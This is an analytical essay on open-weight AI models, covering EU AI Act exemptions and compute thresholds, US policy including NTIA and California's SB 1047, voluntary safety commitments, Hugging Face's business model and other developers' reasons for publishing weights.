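In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023), Delangue accepted that fully open systems can attract malicious actors, but argued that fully closed ones shut out researchers, auditors and democratic institutions. He called Hugging Face's compromise "ethical openness", which combined documentation, gated access and moderation by users. He asked Congress for more money for NIST, the American standards agency, and for a national pool of computing power for researchers and small companies.

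Some of the evidence was thin. Delangue cited a Stanford University study of how well model makers complied with the draft EU AI Act, in which only BigScience scored above 75%. Many of the criteria concerned disclosure, which favours an open project and reveals little about misuse. He also told Congress that the Hub had more than 250,000 model cards. The Hub held roughly that many models, so nearly every model would have needed a card, but Laufer and colleagues later found that a third had none.

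Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether Congress should require licences or only registration, which would let officials and auditors keep watch. According to the U.S. House record, Rumman Chowdhury, a Harvard fellow in responsible AI, thought strict licensing would stop students from experimenting and might suit only products with very many users. Delangue said some people compare Hugging Face to a giant library. He argued that society should accept the use of copyrighted work for open science but treat private commercial use differently. These uses are hard to separate because companies such as Meta and Alibaba publish models for commercial reasons.

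In Europe, the Parliament had just proposed duties for the makers of all "foundation models", meaning large models that people can adapt to many tasks. According to Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), this prompted the think tank to publish a joint response on 26 July with Hugging Face, GitHub, EleutherAI, Creative Commons and LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training datasets. In the joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, the six groups raised practical objections:

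- A quality management system requires a finished product and staff who know the law, and a volunteer project usually has neither.
- Independent auditors are expensive, although outsiders can examine a published model more easily than a closed one.
- A group that trains on a borrowed supercomputer cannot measure the energy it uses, because only the machine's operator has the figures.
- Developers would have to keep documents for ten years, but EleutherAI spent almost three years as a volunteer group with no legal entity to take on such a duty.

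The groups accepted that all foundation models on the market should meet basic requirements for transparency, data governance, documentation and risk assessment, but wanted the heavier duties to apply only to commercial models or those above some threshold. GitHub argued separately, in *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, that lawmakers should not treat open projects like commercial products. GitHub's position was unusual because its owner, Microsoft, also sells access to closed models.

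### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, which places heavier duties on models above a threshold, much as the six groups had proposed. As a rule of thumb, the rules for general-purpose models cover any model that can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official copy of the main provision, includes an exemption for open-source models, except those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

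| Duty | Ordinary open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
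| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | Yes |

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) explained that developers of ordinary open-source models must still meet the two duties on copyright and training content because publishing weights doesn't reveal what data the developer used. Under the European Commission's *Recital 104*, transparency and an open licence are not enough to excuse developers of the most capable models from the rules on systemic risk.

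A developer qualifies for the exemption only if anyone may obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, and the weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. The guidelines disqualify licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence fails this test because of its limit of 700 million monthly users. The Qwen licence that Toscano described, with its limit of 100 million, would fail too.

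Developers may gate access to a model for safety reasons if they do not exclude people unfairly, for example by country. But the Commission treats collecting personal data as a form of payment unless the developer uses the data only to keep the model secure. A developer who gates a model on the Hub and adds applicants' email addresses to a marketing list could therefore lose the exemption.

The Commission's definition of open source is stricter than that of many companies but looser than the Open Source Initiative's. It doesn't require developers to release the training code or a detailed account of the data, and it lets them forbid uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, if the limits are proportionate. BLOOM's licence restricts 13 uses, so it might meet the Commission's definition, though it fails the Initiative's.

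### Where the thresholds fall

Developers commonly estimate the number of operations it takes to train a language model as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights used for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the systemic-risk threshold, so Meta has only the ordinary duties for this model, but its licence disqualifies it from the open-source exemption. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold.

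Efficient developers can train very capable models and stay below the systemic-risk threshold. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. In March 2025 DeepSeek published an updated version under the permissive MIT licence, so it could qualify for the exemption even though it competed with far more expensive models. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, but must first gather the evidence. It may also accept a developer's argument that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced, but it will not accept safeguards as a reason to change the classification.

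People who alter a model rarely take on its developer's duties. Under the guidelines, they become providers, the Act's term for those responsible for a model, only if they change it significantly. The Commission's indicative test is whether they used more than a third of the original training computation. For Llama 3.1 70B, that would mean training on about 5 trillion more tokens. Volunteers who quantise models fall below this threshold, but so does anyone who removes a model's refusals, which takes very little computation. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that removing refusals significantly changed the systemic risk.

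The rules are lighter still for hosts. If a developer uploads a model to somebody else's repository, the guidelines treat the developer, not the host, as the provider. Recital 103 adds that offering AI components through an open repository is not in itself a form of monetisation, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm. The 2023 coalition had also asked the EU not to count uploading a component to a public repository as placing it on the market, but the guidelines list a model's first upload to a public hub as an example of placing it on the market.

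Hugging Face is a provider when it trains its own models. Its SmolLM3, published in July 2025, has 3 billion weights and took about 2 × 10²³ operations to train, just enough to count as a general-purpose model. As a host, Hugging Face also has duties under other EU laws, including the Digital Services Act, which requires hosts to let people report illegal content and to deal with those reports.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission could impose fines from 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models, including Llama 3.1, comply. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not legally binding, so a court could read the exemption differently. In June 2026 the Parliament approved a package to simplify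 the law, along with a ban on "nudifier" apps (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The package left the exemption in Article 53 unchanged.

### Why the US chose to monitor open weights

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, whether the government should restrict the release of powerful models' weights. NTIA (2024) advised against restricting the models available at the time and proposed a three-stage monitoring programme. Officials would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds for particular risks and, if necessary, restrict access to the weights or take other measures, such as controlling materials needed for a biological weapon.

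NTIA based its conclusion on marginal risk, according to the law firm Akin's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). But Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's admission that measuring this risk was "extremely difficult". NTIA therefore judged that the evidence did not justify restrictions, but did not predict that later models would be safe. It left the government to decide how much danger would justify restricting a model. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the government had published any threshold for doing so.

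### California's SB 1047

California came closer to binding rules with Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could help cause mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage, for example through a cyberattack, and take reasonable care to prevent such harm. The attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

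The shutdown requirement alarmed open developers because they cannot switch off copies of their models on other people's computers. Legislators amended the bill so that the requirement applied only to copies under the developer's control. This made the requirement possible to meet, but it would not cover the copies people worried about most.

Responsibility for derivatives was harder to settle. Under the bill, the original developer would have remained responsible for altered versions unless somebody else had spent at least $10 million and 3 × 10²⁵ operations on fine-tuning. Meta argued that developers could not foresee everything others might do with a model, and that the risk of lawsuits would discourage them from publishing. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, also warned that the bill would harm open-source work, and Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face sent joint comments to the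 legislature. The bill's supporters could reply that removing a model's refusals is cheap and common, so a developer should expect it and test for it before release. The bill required only reasonable care, and a developer who had done such tests would have had a defence.

The objections concerned future models more than existing ones. Even the largest Llama 3.1 model used less than half the computation needed for the bill to apply, so no open model of the time was covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He pointed out that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The veto therefore did little to settle whether open developers should be responsible for modified versions of their models. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers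 to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, whether their models are open or closed, but has no shutdown requirement.

### The 2025 AI Action Plan

When the Trump administration asked for ideas for an AI plan in March 2025, Hugging Face presented openness as a way for America to compete. In its submission, the company asked the government to expand the national research computing pool that Delangue had supported in 2023, reserve some publicly funded computing power for open projects, and give tax incentives to organisations that share data. It worried that licensing deals between publishers and closed labs, some worth hundreds of millions of dollars, would prevent small developers from getting good training data. VentureBeat contrasted this with OpenAI's requests to the administration for freedom to train on copyrighted material and relief from state laws.

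Delangue had told Congress in 2023 that open systems can attract malicious actors, but the submission did not discuss that risk. Its section on security dealt with documentation, secure file formats and models that run without an internet connection. The company also wrote that $4 billion invested in open systems could generate $8 trillion in value, but these figures come from research on existing open-source software and do not predict the return on new investment in AI. The $8 trillion is an estimate of what companies would have to spend if they could not use that software. The submission also cited Hugging Face's OlympicCoder as beating Anthropic's Claude 3.7, describing this as a mathematics result in one place and a programming result in another.

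The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, encouraged open-source and open-weight models because start-ups can adapt them freely, organisations can use them without sending sensitive data to a supplier, and researchers need them. Another aim was for American open models to become a worldwide standard. The plan supported more computing power for researchers, as Hugging Face had asked, and left the decision of whether to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer". It is unclear how much Hugging Face's lobbying contributed, because DeepSeek's success that January had already made American officials worry about losing the market for open models to China.

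Under the same plan, CAISI was to test frontier models for national-security risks and study Chinese models. This continued some of the monitoring NTIA had recommended, but without agreed thresholds for restricting a model.

### Who signed the safety commitments

Between 2023 and 2025, governments also asked companies to make voluntary promises about safety.

- The White House commitments of July 2023 covered matters such as testing models before release and protecting unreleased weights. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in 2024.
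- At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish a safety framework and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below limits they had set. The UK government listed Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Four more companies joined by February 2025: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia.
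- The EU's code of practice of July 2025 sets out ways to comply with the AI Act on transparency, copyright and safety. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies and groups that had signed all of it. The best known were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral and Cohere. The others were Black Forest Labs, Aleph Alpha, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Bria AI, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

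| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) | No | Yes | No |
| 01.AI and MiniMax | No | Joined later | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot | No | No | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | Joined later | No |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Mistral was only three months old when the first companies signed the White House commitments. Chinese developers had little reason to sign promises made to the American government. They were also absent from the other lists, but in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance.

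Meta refused to sign the EU code, claiming that the code restricts innovation and that Europe is on the wrong path, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The AI Act still applies to Meta. A company that rejects the code has to show by other means that it complies with the Act, and can expect more requests for information.

### What a host could promise

Critics see Hugging Face's absence from all three lists as a gap in accountability. The company distributes many of the strongest open models, including those of Alibaba and DeepSeek, which also signed none of the three. If one of these models turned out to be dangerous, the only commitments officials could hold Hugging Face to would be its own content rules, which it can change.

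Platforms answer that such commitments were written for companies that train frontier models. The joint paper of 2023 had already criticized duties "drafted with closed and proprietary AI development in mind", and the wording of the commitments largely supports that criticism. A host does not decide whether to train a model, and it has no unreleased weights of other developers to protect. Hugging Face's own models are far too small to fall under the EU code's safety chapter. Signing would have committed the company to very little regarding the millions of models that other people upload.

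This answer applies to a host but not to developers such as DeepSeek, which train models close to the frontier. Publishing weights also doesn't prevent a company from signing. Mistral, IBM and Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image models, all signed the EU code.

METR counted twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies by late 2025. They included Meta but not Mistral or Zhipu, which had both promised in Seoul to produce one.

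In April 2024 Civitai joined Amazon, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and others in adopting principles against child sexual abuse material, drawn up by the American non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. The principles cover companies that host other people's models as well as those that train them. Hosts are expected to check models for this danger and remove those that produce such material. None of the three government-backed commitments included similar measures for hosts on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

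## Since 2023: how open companies earn money and what that rewards

Hugging Face stores public models for free and earns its money from customers who want privacy, computing power or extra storage. By June 2026 these customers were paying it about $100 million a year. OpenAI earns hundreds of times as much, but it also has to pay to train its models.

### What Hugging Face sells

| Product | List price | What the customer gets |
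|---|---|---|
| PRO subscription | $9 a month | More private storage and larger usage allowances |
| Team subscription | $20 per user a month | A shared workspace with access controls |
| Enterprise subscription | From $50 per user a month | Extra security controls and service guarantees |
| Inference Endpoints | From $0.033 an hour for a basic processor to about $80 an hour for eight Nvidia H100s | A model running on hardware reserved for that customer |
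| Storage | $8 to $18 per terabyte a month | Space for models and datasets |

These prices come from Contrary Research, the company-profile site Komo, and The Next Web's *Hugging Face built a $4.5 billion empire on free AI models*. Computing is the product on which a single customer can spend the most. One machine with eight H100s costs $80 an hour, or about $700,000 if it runs all year (80 × 8,760 hours), as much as about 6,500 PRO subscriptions.

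Hugging Face also works with larger suppliers. Amazon has offered Hugging Face's products to cloud customers since February 2023, and Dell helps companies run models from the Hub on their own premises. Hugging Face and Nvidia rent out large groups of processors for the length of a training run.

Consulting used to matter more to Hugging Face. Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, attributed Hugging Face's 2023 growth mainly to consulting contracts with Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. By the summer of 2026, The Next Web listed the company's sources of income as cloud services, storage and subscriptions.

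Hugging Face built a system to store the Hub's huge model files cheaply, and now rents it to others. In June 2026 Arcee, an American AI lab, moved its files from Amazon to Hugging Face under a contract worth several million dollars. In *Fireside Chat with Datadog CEO Olivier Pomel and Hugging Face CEO* (2026), recorded the same month, Delangue said the site had taken in three petabytes (3,000 terabytes) of private models and datasets in a week. If that pace lasted a year and customers paid list price for all of it, storage would add between $15 million and $34 million to annual income. The true amount would be lower, since subscriptions include some storage.

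The company also sells small robots, but even 20,000 of them at $500 each would bring in only $10 million before the cost of parts.

Hugging Face has no system for paying the people who make the models. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*, quotes Eric Hartford, creator of the open-weight model Dolphin: "If I got a dollar for every download of Dolphin I'd be rich." Volunteers usually can't make their money back elsewhere, as Alibaba can.

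### The 2023 funding round

In August 2023 Hugging Face raised $235 million from companies that compete with one another. SiliconANGLE's *Tech giants back $235M round for open-source AI startup Hugging Face* (2023) lists the chipmakers Intel, Nvidia, Qualcomm and AMD as investors, along with Amazon, Google, IBM and Salesforce. Amazon and Google sell rival cloud services and design their own AI chips. The round valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion and brought its total funding to $395 million, according to BNN Bloomberg.

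Hugging Face's revenue at the time cannot explain the price. The Information reported that Salesforce, which led the round, was paying more than 100 times annualised revenue, so the company was taking in less than $45 million a year.

The chip and cloud companies had a practical reason to want a stake in Hugging Face. A chip is easier to sell if popular models run well on it from the day they come out, and Hugging Face maintains the software that many people use to load those models. Its Optimum library, for instance, has separate packages for Nvidia, Intel and Amazon chips. Hugging Face had a financial reason to stay neutral, because many of its shareholders were rivals and none would have wanted it to neglect their hardware in favour of a competitor's. In 2025 it reportedly turned down a $500 million investment that would have made Nvidia its largest minority shareholder, but a year later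 it agreed to sell Nvidia the whole company.

In November 2025 Delangue said that Hugging Face still had about half of the roughly $400 million, SiliconANGLE reported. The company had therefore spent only about $200 million more than it earned in nine years. By July 2026 he was describing it as close to profitability, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Nvidia Confirms $12.93B Acquisition of Hugging Face*.

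### What the average user brings in

Hugging Face is private, so outsiders rely on its executives' remarks and on estimates for its revenue. Most of these give annualised revenue, or run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

*Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) discusses the company passing $100 million in annual recurring revenue, which counts only income expected to repeat. Sacra dates this to June 2026. On 24 August, when the company was close to selling itself, The Information (2026) reported that annualised revenue had jumped to $150 million. A few large contracts can sharply raise annualised revenue, and one good month may not last, so the June figure is safer for calculations.

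Sacra estimates that the company's revenue run rate was $53 million at the end of 2024 and $81 million at the end of 2025. If it rose steadily between those dates, revenue for 2025 was about $67 million. Some reference pages list $150 million for 2025, and Contrary Research estimates $130 million for 2024. Both figures look too high, because the company passed $100 million only in mid-2026 and nobody has reported an earlier fall in its income.

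Suppose that 97% of users pay nothing, and take the 18 million users that Nvidia gave reporters in September:

- 3% of 18 million = 540,000 paying users
- $100 million ÷ 540,000 ≈ $185 a year for each paying user
- $100 million ÷ 18 million ≈ $5.60 a year for each user

The dates don't quite match, because Delangue was still citing 15 million users in June. At that number of users, revenue is $222 per paying user and $6.70 per user overall.

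The $185 average falls between the annual price of a PRO subscription ($108) and a Team membership ($240), but enterprise contracts raise it. Contrary Research counted more than 2,000 paying enterprise customers in June 2025. If 2,000 of them spent $25,000 each, they would supply half the revenue, and the other 538,000 payers would average $93. That is less than a year of PRO, so it would mean either that many people subscribe for only a few months or that fewer than 3% of users pay.

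Huang writes in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that more than 200,000 companies use the platform. Forlini calls them "enterprise clients", but most of them probably use only the free services.

Free hosting costs real money. A published cloud price gives a rough idea of how much, and Hugging Face's own price list will do. If the Hub held 200 petabytes, or 200,000 terabytes, a customer storing that much would pay:

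- at $8 per terabyte: $1.6 million a month, or $19.2 million a year
- at $18 per terabyte: $3.6 million a month, or $43.2 million a year

This equals between 19% and 43% of the June run rate, not counting the cost of downloads. The company's real costs are lower because the list price includes a profit and the company's system stores identical pieces of different files only once. Delangue says this makes it three times as efficient as Amazon's standard storage. If so, the bill falls to between $6.4 million and $14.4 million.

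Hugging Face accepts this cost because free users bring in paying ones. An engineer who used the Hub at university may later choose it for an employer that can pay. This rewards the company for attracting as many users and hosting as many models as possible, including models that will never earn anything themselves.

### How frontier labs earn their money

Frontier labs charge for subscriptions and for each token their models process. What they earn above their running costs must cover the cost of training, which they rarely publish. Contrary Research estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million, more than twice the investor money Hugging Face had spent in nine years.

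Suppose a lab spends $490 million on training a model and sells its output at $50 per million tokens, the list price of Anthropic's Fable 5. If running the model costs half the price, the lab keeps $25 per million tokens and has to sell 19.6 trillion tokens to recover the training cost. If it published the weights, a cloud company with the same running costs but no training bill could offer the model at $26 and still make money. The lab would then have to cut its price almost to its running costs, and might never recover the $490 million.

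Latka, a database of software companies, puts OpenAI's revenue at $40 billion, about 267 times Hugging Face's $150 million. Latka's figures are rough. For example, it lists 769 employees at Hugging Face, while The Next Web reports 250. But even half of Latka's figure for OpenAI would be about 133 times Hugging Face's revenue.

Sellers of open models earn much less per token than sellers of closed ones. The Open Source Initiative, drawing on Mozilla's data, reports that open models process 20% of tokens but receive 4% of the revenue. Closed models therefore earn (96 ÷ 80) ÷ (4 ÷ 20) = 6 times as much per token. Lower prices explain part of the gap. NeuronFeed, summarising Mozilla's report, writes that open models typically cost about a third as much as comparable closed ones. The rest may come from customers choosing small, cheap open models for simple jobs. A developer that publishes its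 weights therefore needs a reason besides usage revenue to pay for training.

### Meta's change of course

Meta makes its money from advertising and has never depended on selling access to a model. A free model can hurt rivals that do sell access, because customers who find it good enough will stop paying for the rivals' models or demand a lower price. Meta could also use free work by outsiders such as Georgi Gerganov, who wrote software that made Llama models run faster and on cheaper machines. Nolan (2026) writes in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Llama gave the company influence over the wider AI field even while competitors earned more from their closed models.

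Meta's commitment to open releases began to weaken in 2025. Llama 4 disappointed many developers, and in July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced as it approached "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people at everything. Fortune (2025) took this as a sign that the company might scale back its releases. On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights or describing its architecture or methods, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Meta put the model straight into Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and its smart glasses.

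Four months later Meta reversed again and returned to open weights, releasing Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026. The model has 30 billion weights, is small enough to run on a computer with one consumer graphics card, and carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). Meta trained it by distillation from the closed Muse Spark. It also promised to publish the weights of its most advanced model, Muse Spark 1.2.

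Zuckerberg explained the change in a 6,500-word essay. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports the essay's main argument, that people in general will be worse off if a few companies or governments control superintelligence. Zuckerberg also wanted American policy to accept distillation and to remove what he saw as hurdles for American open models. These changes would help Meta, which trails OpenAI and Anthropic and stands to gain if it may train on their models' outputs.

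The promise left Meta some leeway. Futurum Group's market analysis, *Meta Reopens Its Models*, pointed out that Zuckerberg had committed Meta to releasing "some" open models. It also noted that Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI lab, had spoken of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which need not be the model Meta itself uses.

Meta did follow through, announcing the weights on 15 October in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion for each token, and Meta advertises it as running on Apple's M5 Ultra desktop computers. Even at 4 bits per weight it takes up about 408 gigabytes, so few people own a machine that can hold it. Unlike Glimmer, the model comes with a licence Meta wrote itself, as shown by the label on Unsloth's quantised copy, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*.

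Meta seems more likely to stop publishing its models if its own apps come to depend on having one that competitors lack, or if it decides that selling access pays better, than if it merely catches up. Being behind could explain why it published during the Llama years and again in August, and Nolan also suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum. But Meta was also behind in April 2026, when it kept Muse Spark closed.

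A company that sells access to its models might also come to value what it can learn from users. The investor Tomasz Tunguz argues that Meta sells access to its hosted models below the usual price to collect examples of how people use them, which it can train on. He estimates the subsidy at $1.24 per million tokens, which he considers cheap compared with buying data from specialist firms. If Tunguz is right about the motive, Meta has a reason not to release its best models for download, since it gets no such examples from copies that other people run.

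### Why other developers publish, and what would stop them

**Mistral** uses free models to advertise paid ones. A company can try an open Mistral model, then pay for a stronger one, for API access, or for help running the model. Contrary Research calls Mistral both a competitor and a supplier to Hugging Face, since many people get Mistral's models from the Hub. Investors had put about €2.8 billion into Mistral by January 2026 and will eventually expect a return. Mistral would publish less if cloud companies took its customers by hosting its free models more cheaply. It has already kept some of its stronger models for paying customers.

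**Chinese developers** have had to win users abroad who did not know their names and might not trust a Chinese company with their data. Publishing weights helps with both problems, because foreign companies can test the models on their own machines. UC Today's *Mozilla Report* says that a directive from China's State Council promotes open-weight releases to spread Chinese AI and reduce dependence on American closed platforms. Alibaba also earns money when new Qwen users rent its cloud servers.

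These companies have started looking for more income. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised the price of output from its own service to between 2.3 and 4.6 times its previous level, the first increase in an open model's list price that Mozilla had recorded. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 in the middle of July and published the weights on the 27th, so for almost two weeks nobody else could sell the model. The wait for K3.1 Pro's weights lasted into the following month. If the delay proves profitable, Moonshot could lengthen it until the open version is nearly obsolete when it comes out. A Chinese developer would stop releasing weights altogether if the government decided its best models were too valuable to share, or if it had enough loyal customers to charge them all.

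**Chipmakers** want more people to run AI on their processors. The portfolio manager Jed Ellerbroek estimates that about 70% of Nvidia's revenue comes from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). Several of these companies are designing their own chips, and Nvidia would lose a lot of revenue if even one stopped buying from it. A hospital or bank that runs an open model itself is a new customer for hardware, whereas one that pays OpenAI only adds to the business of a company Nvidia already depends on.

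Nvidia took in $96.2 billion in a single quarter of 2026, so it can treat the cost of training an open model as a marketing expense. The spending makes sense only while open models lead people to Nvidia chips. AI Central describes a leading open-weight model trained without Nvidia hardware. If users could run open models equally well on any chip, Nvidia would have less reason to pay for them. It might also hold back if OpenAI or another of its biggest customers complained that it was giving away a competing product.

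**Non-profits** publish because their funders pay them to. The Allen Institute for AI would defeat its purpose if it trained a model and let nobody examine it. Groups like this are more likely to stop publishing because they run out of money or computing time than because secrecy becomes profitable. They may also have reasons not to share everything. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language and uses a licence written to keep the recordings with the communities that supplied them. A fully open release would let any company take those recordings without the speakers' agreement.

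Except for some non-profits, these developers publish because it helps a business that earns its money in other ways, and they can stop when publishing no longer helps.

### Does openness entrench large companies?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, three American researchers on technology and power, argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that publishing models does little by itself to spread power. A company that wants to compete in AI also needs computing power, data, people to label and correct that data, and training software, none of which come with a downloaded model. Nvidia dominates the chips, and a few American companies dominate cloud computing. Meta developed the training software PyTorch, and Google developed TensorFlow. A start-up that builds on a free model usually still pays one of these companies to run it.

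They also argue that openness can strengthen the largest companies. Outsiders who improve an open tool do unpaid work that its owner can easily adopt, because the tool already fits the owner's systems. The owner can also hire engineers already trained on the tool, and it can point to its open releases when it asks governments for lighter rules.

Events since then give them some support. Kimi K3's weights are free to download, but NeuronFeed reports that running the model takes at least eight machines with eight processors each, which limits it to well-funded organisations. Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia signed an open letter in favour of open weights in summer 2026. All three had a commercial interest in the subject, and large companies don't usually campaign for something that threatens their position.

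The main reply is that users are paying less and can leave more easily. Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months. Competition from open models probably contributed, though better chips and price cuts by closed labs did too. In Mozilla's developer survey, half the respondents used both open and closed models, so many could shift work from one to the other without starting over.

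Customers also switch in practice. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever model the customer selects, Google's models received the most requests for 51 weeks until DeepSeek's overtook them in August 2026. OpenRouter's customers probably care more than most about being able to switch, so its figures overstate how readily others do. But open weights make it much easier to change hosts while keeping the same model. Customers who disliked DeepSeek's price rise that month could look for a cheaper host.

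This is a good answer to the fear that one supplier will trap its users, but a weaker one to the claim about who owns the computers. The price of a token can fall 60-fold while the same few companies sell the chips and run the data centres, and those companies may earn more because people use many more tokens. Large companies are even buying the services that make switching easy. The payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter in August for a reported $7.5 billion, two weeks before Nvidia announced its purchase of Hugging Face.

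Widder, Whittaker and West's argument also applies less well to China. Companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek don't control the chips or the main software tools. Publishing gave them a way into a market that others already dominated.

### What Hugging Face gains from more open models

Hugging Face may gain when a developer publishes a new open model. People visit the Hub to download it and upload their own versions. Some need private storage for versions they don't want to share, and some rent a machine to run the model. A new closed model brings Hugging Face much less, because customers use it through its owner's service. If a law stopped developers from publishing their most capable models, Hugging Face would lose business even if it had no duties under that law.

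How Hugging Face earns money matters because its executives are prominent in debates about AI safety. In the June 2026 conversation, Delangue said that a company relying only on an API would be at a disadvantage, because the provider would "milk you as much as possible" and might launch a competing product. He also complained that AI leaders talk too much about catastrophes, such as machines taking over the world, and too little about how AI can create jobs. Both opinions suit his business, because companies that build their own AI need somewhere to store and run it, and a public that fears catastrophe is more likely to support restrictions on open weights.

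Delangue may still be right. His warning about dependence is reasonable, since the owner of a closed model can raise its price or withdraw it. His advice that every company should build its own AI capabilities is less convincing. His interviewer, Olivier Pomel, an early investor in Hugging Face, pointed out that the effort rarely pays off at first and that a better commercial model often appears while a company is customising its own. Mozilla's survey found that developers get open models into working products less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points.

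His argument linking openness to public opinion was weaker. He observed that people in China, where many models are open, think better of AI than people in the United States, where many are closed. He admitted that other factors play a part, and comparing two such different countries can hardly separate those factors from the effect of openness. The comparison also has no bearing on whether people should be afraid of AI.

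Hugging Face's commercial interests favour some kinds of safety. A business will not pay for storage on a site known for spreading viruses, so scanning files for malware protects the company's income as well as its users. It has much less to gain from checking whether a model could help someone attack a hospital's network, because the hospital is probably not a customer and the person who downloads the model may be satisfied with it. Such checks also take staff. Hugging Face has 250 employees, most of whom do other work, and more than 3 million public models, or about 12,000 per employee.

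Frontier labs have the opposite interest. OpenAI and Anthropic would face fewer cheap competitors if governments restricted open weights, so their warnings about open models deserve the same scrutiny. Statements are more persuasive when they go against the speaker's interest, as when Delangue told Congress in 2023 that open systems can attract malicious actors, or when Altman conceded that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history.

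## 2025 and 2026: who makes and uses the models on Hugging Face

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's closed o1 in mathematics and programming. Anyone could download it under the permissive MIT licence. R1 became the most liked model on the Hub, where Meta's Llama family had led. By that summer, Chinese language models had overtaken American ones in total downloads.

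### Chinese releases after DeepSeek's R1

R1 has 671 billion weights, far too many for a home computer. DeepSeek therefore fine-tuned six smaller models on R1's answers, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Llama. Someone who ran "DeepSeek" on a laptop was usually running a fine-tuned Qwen or Llama model.

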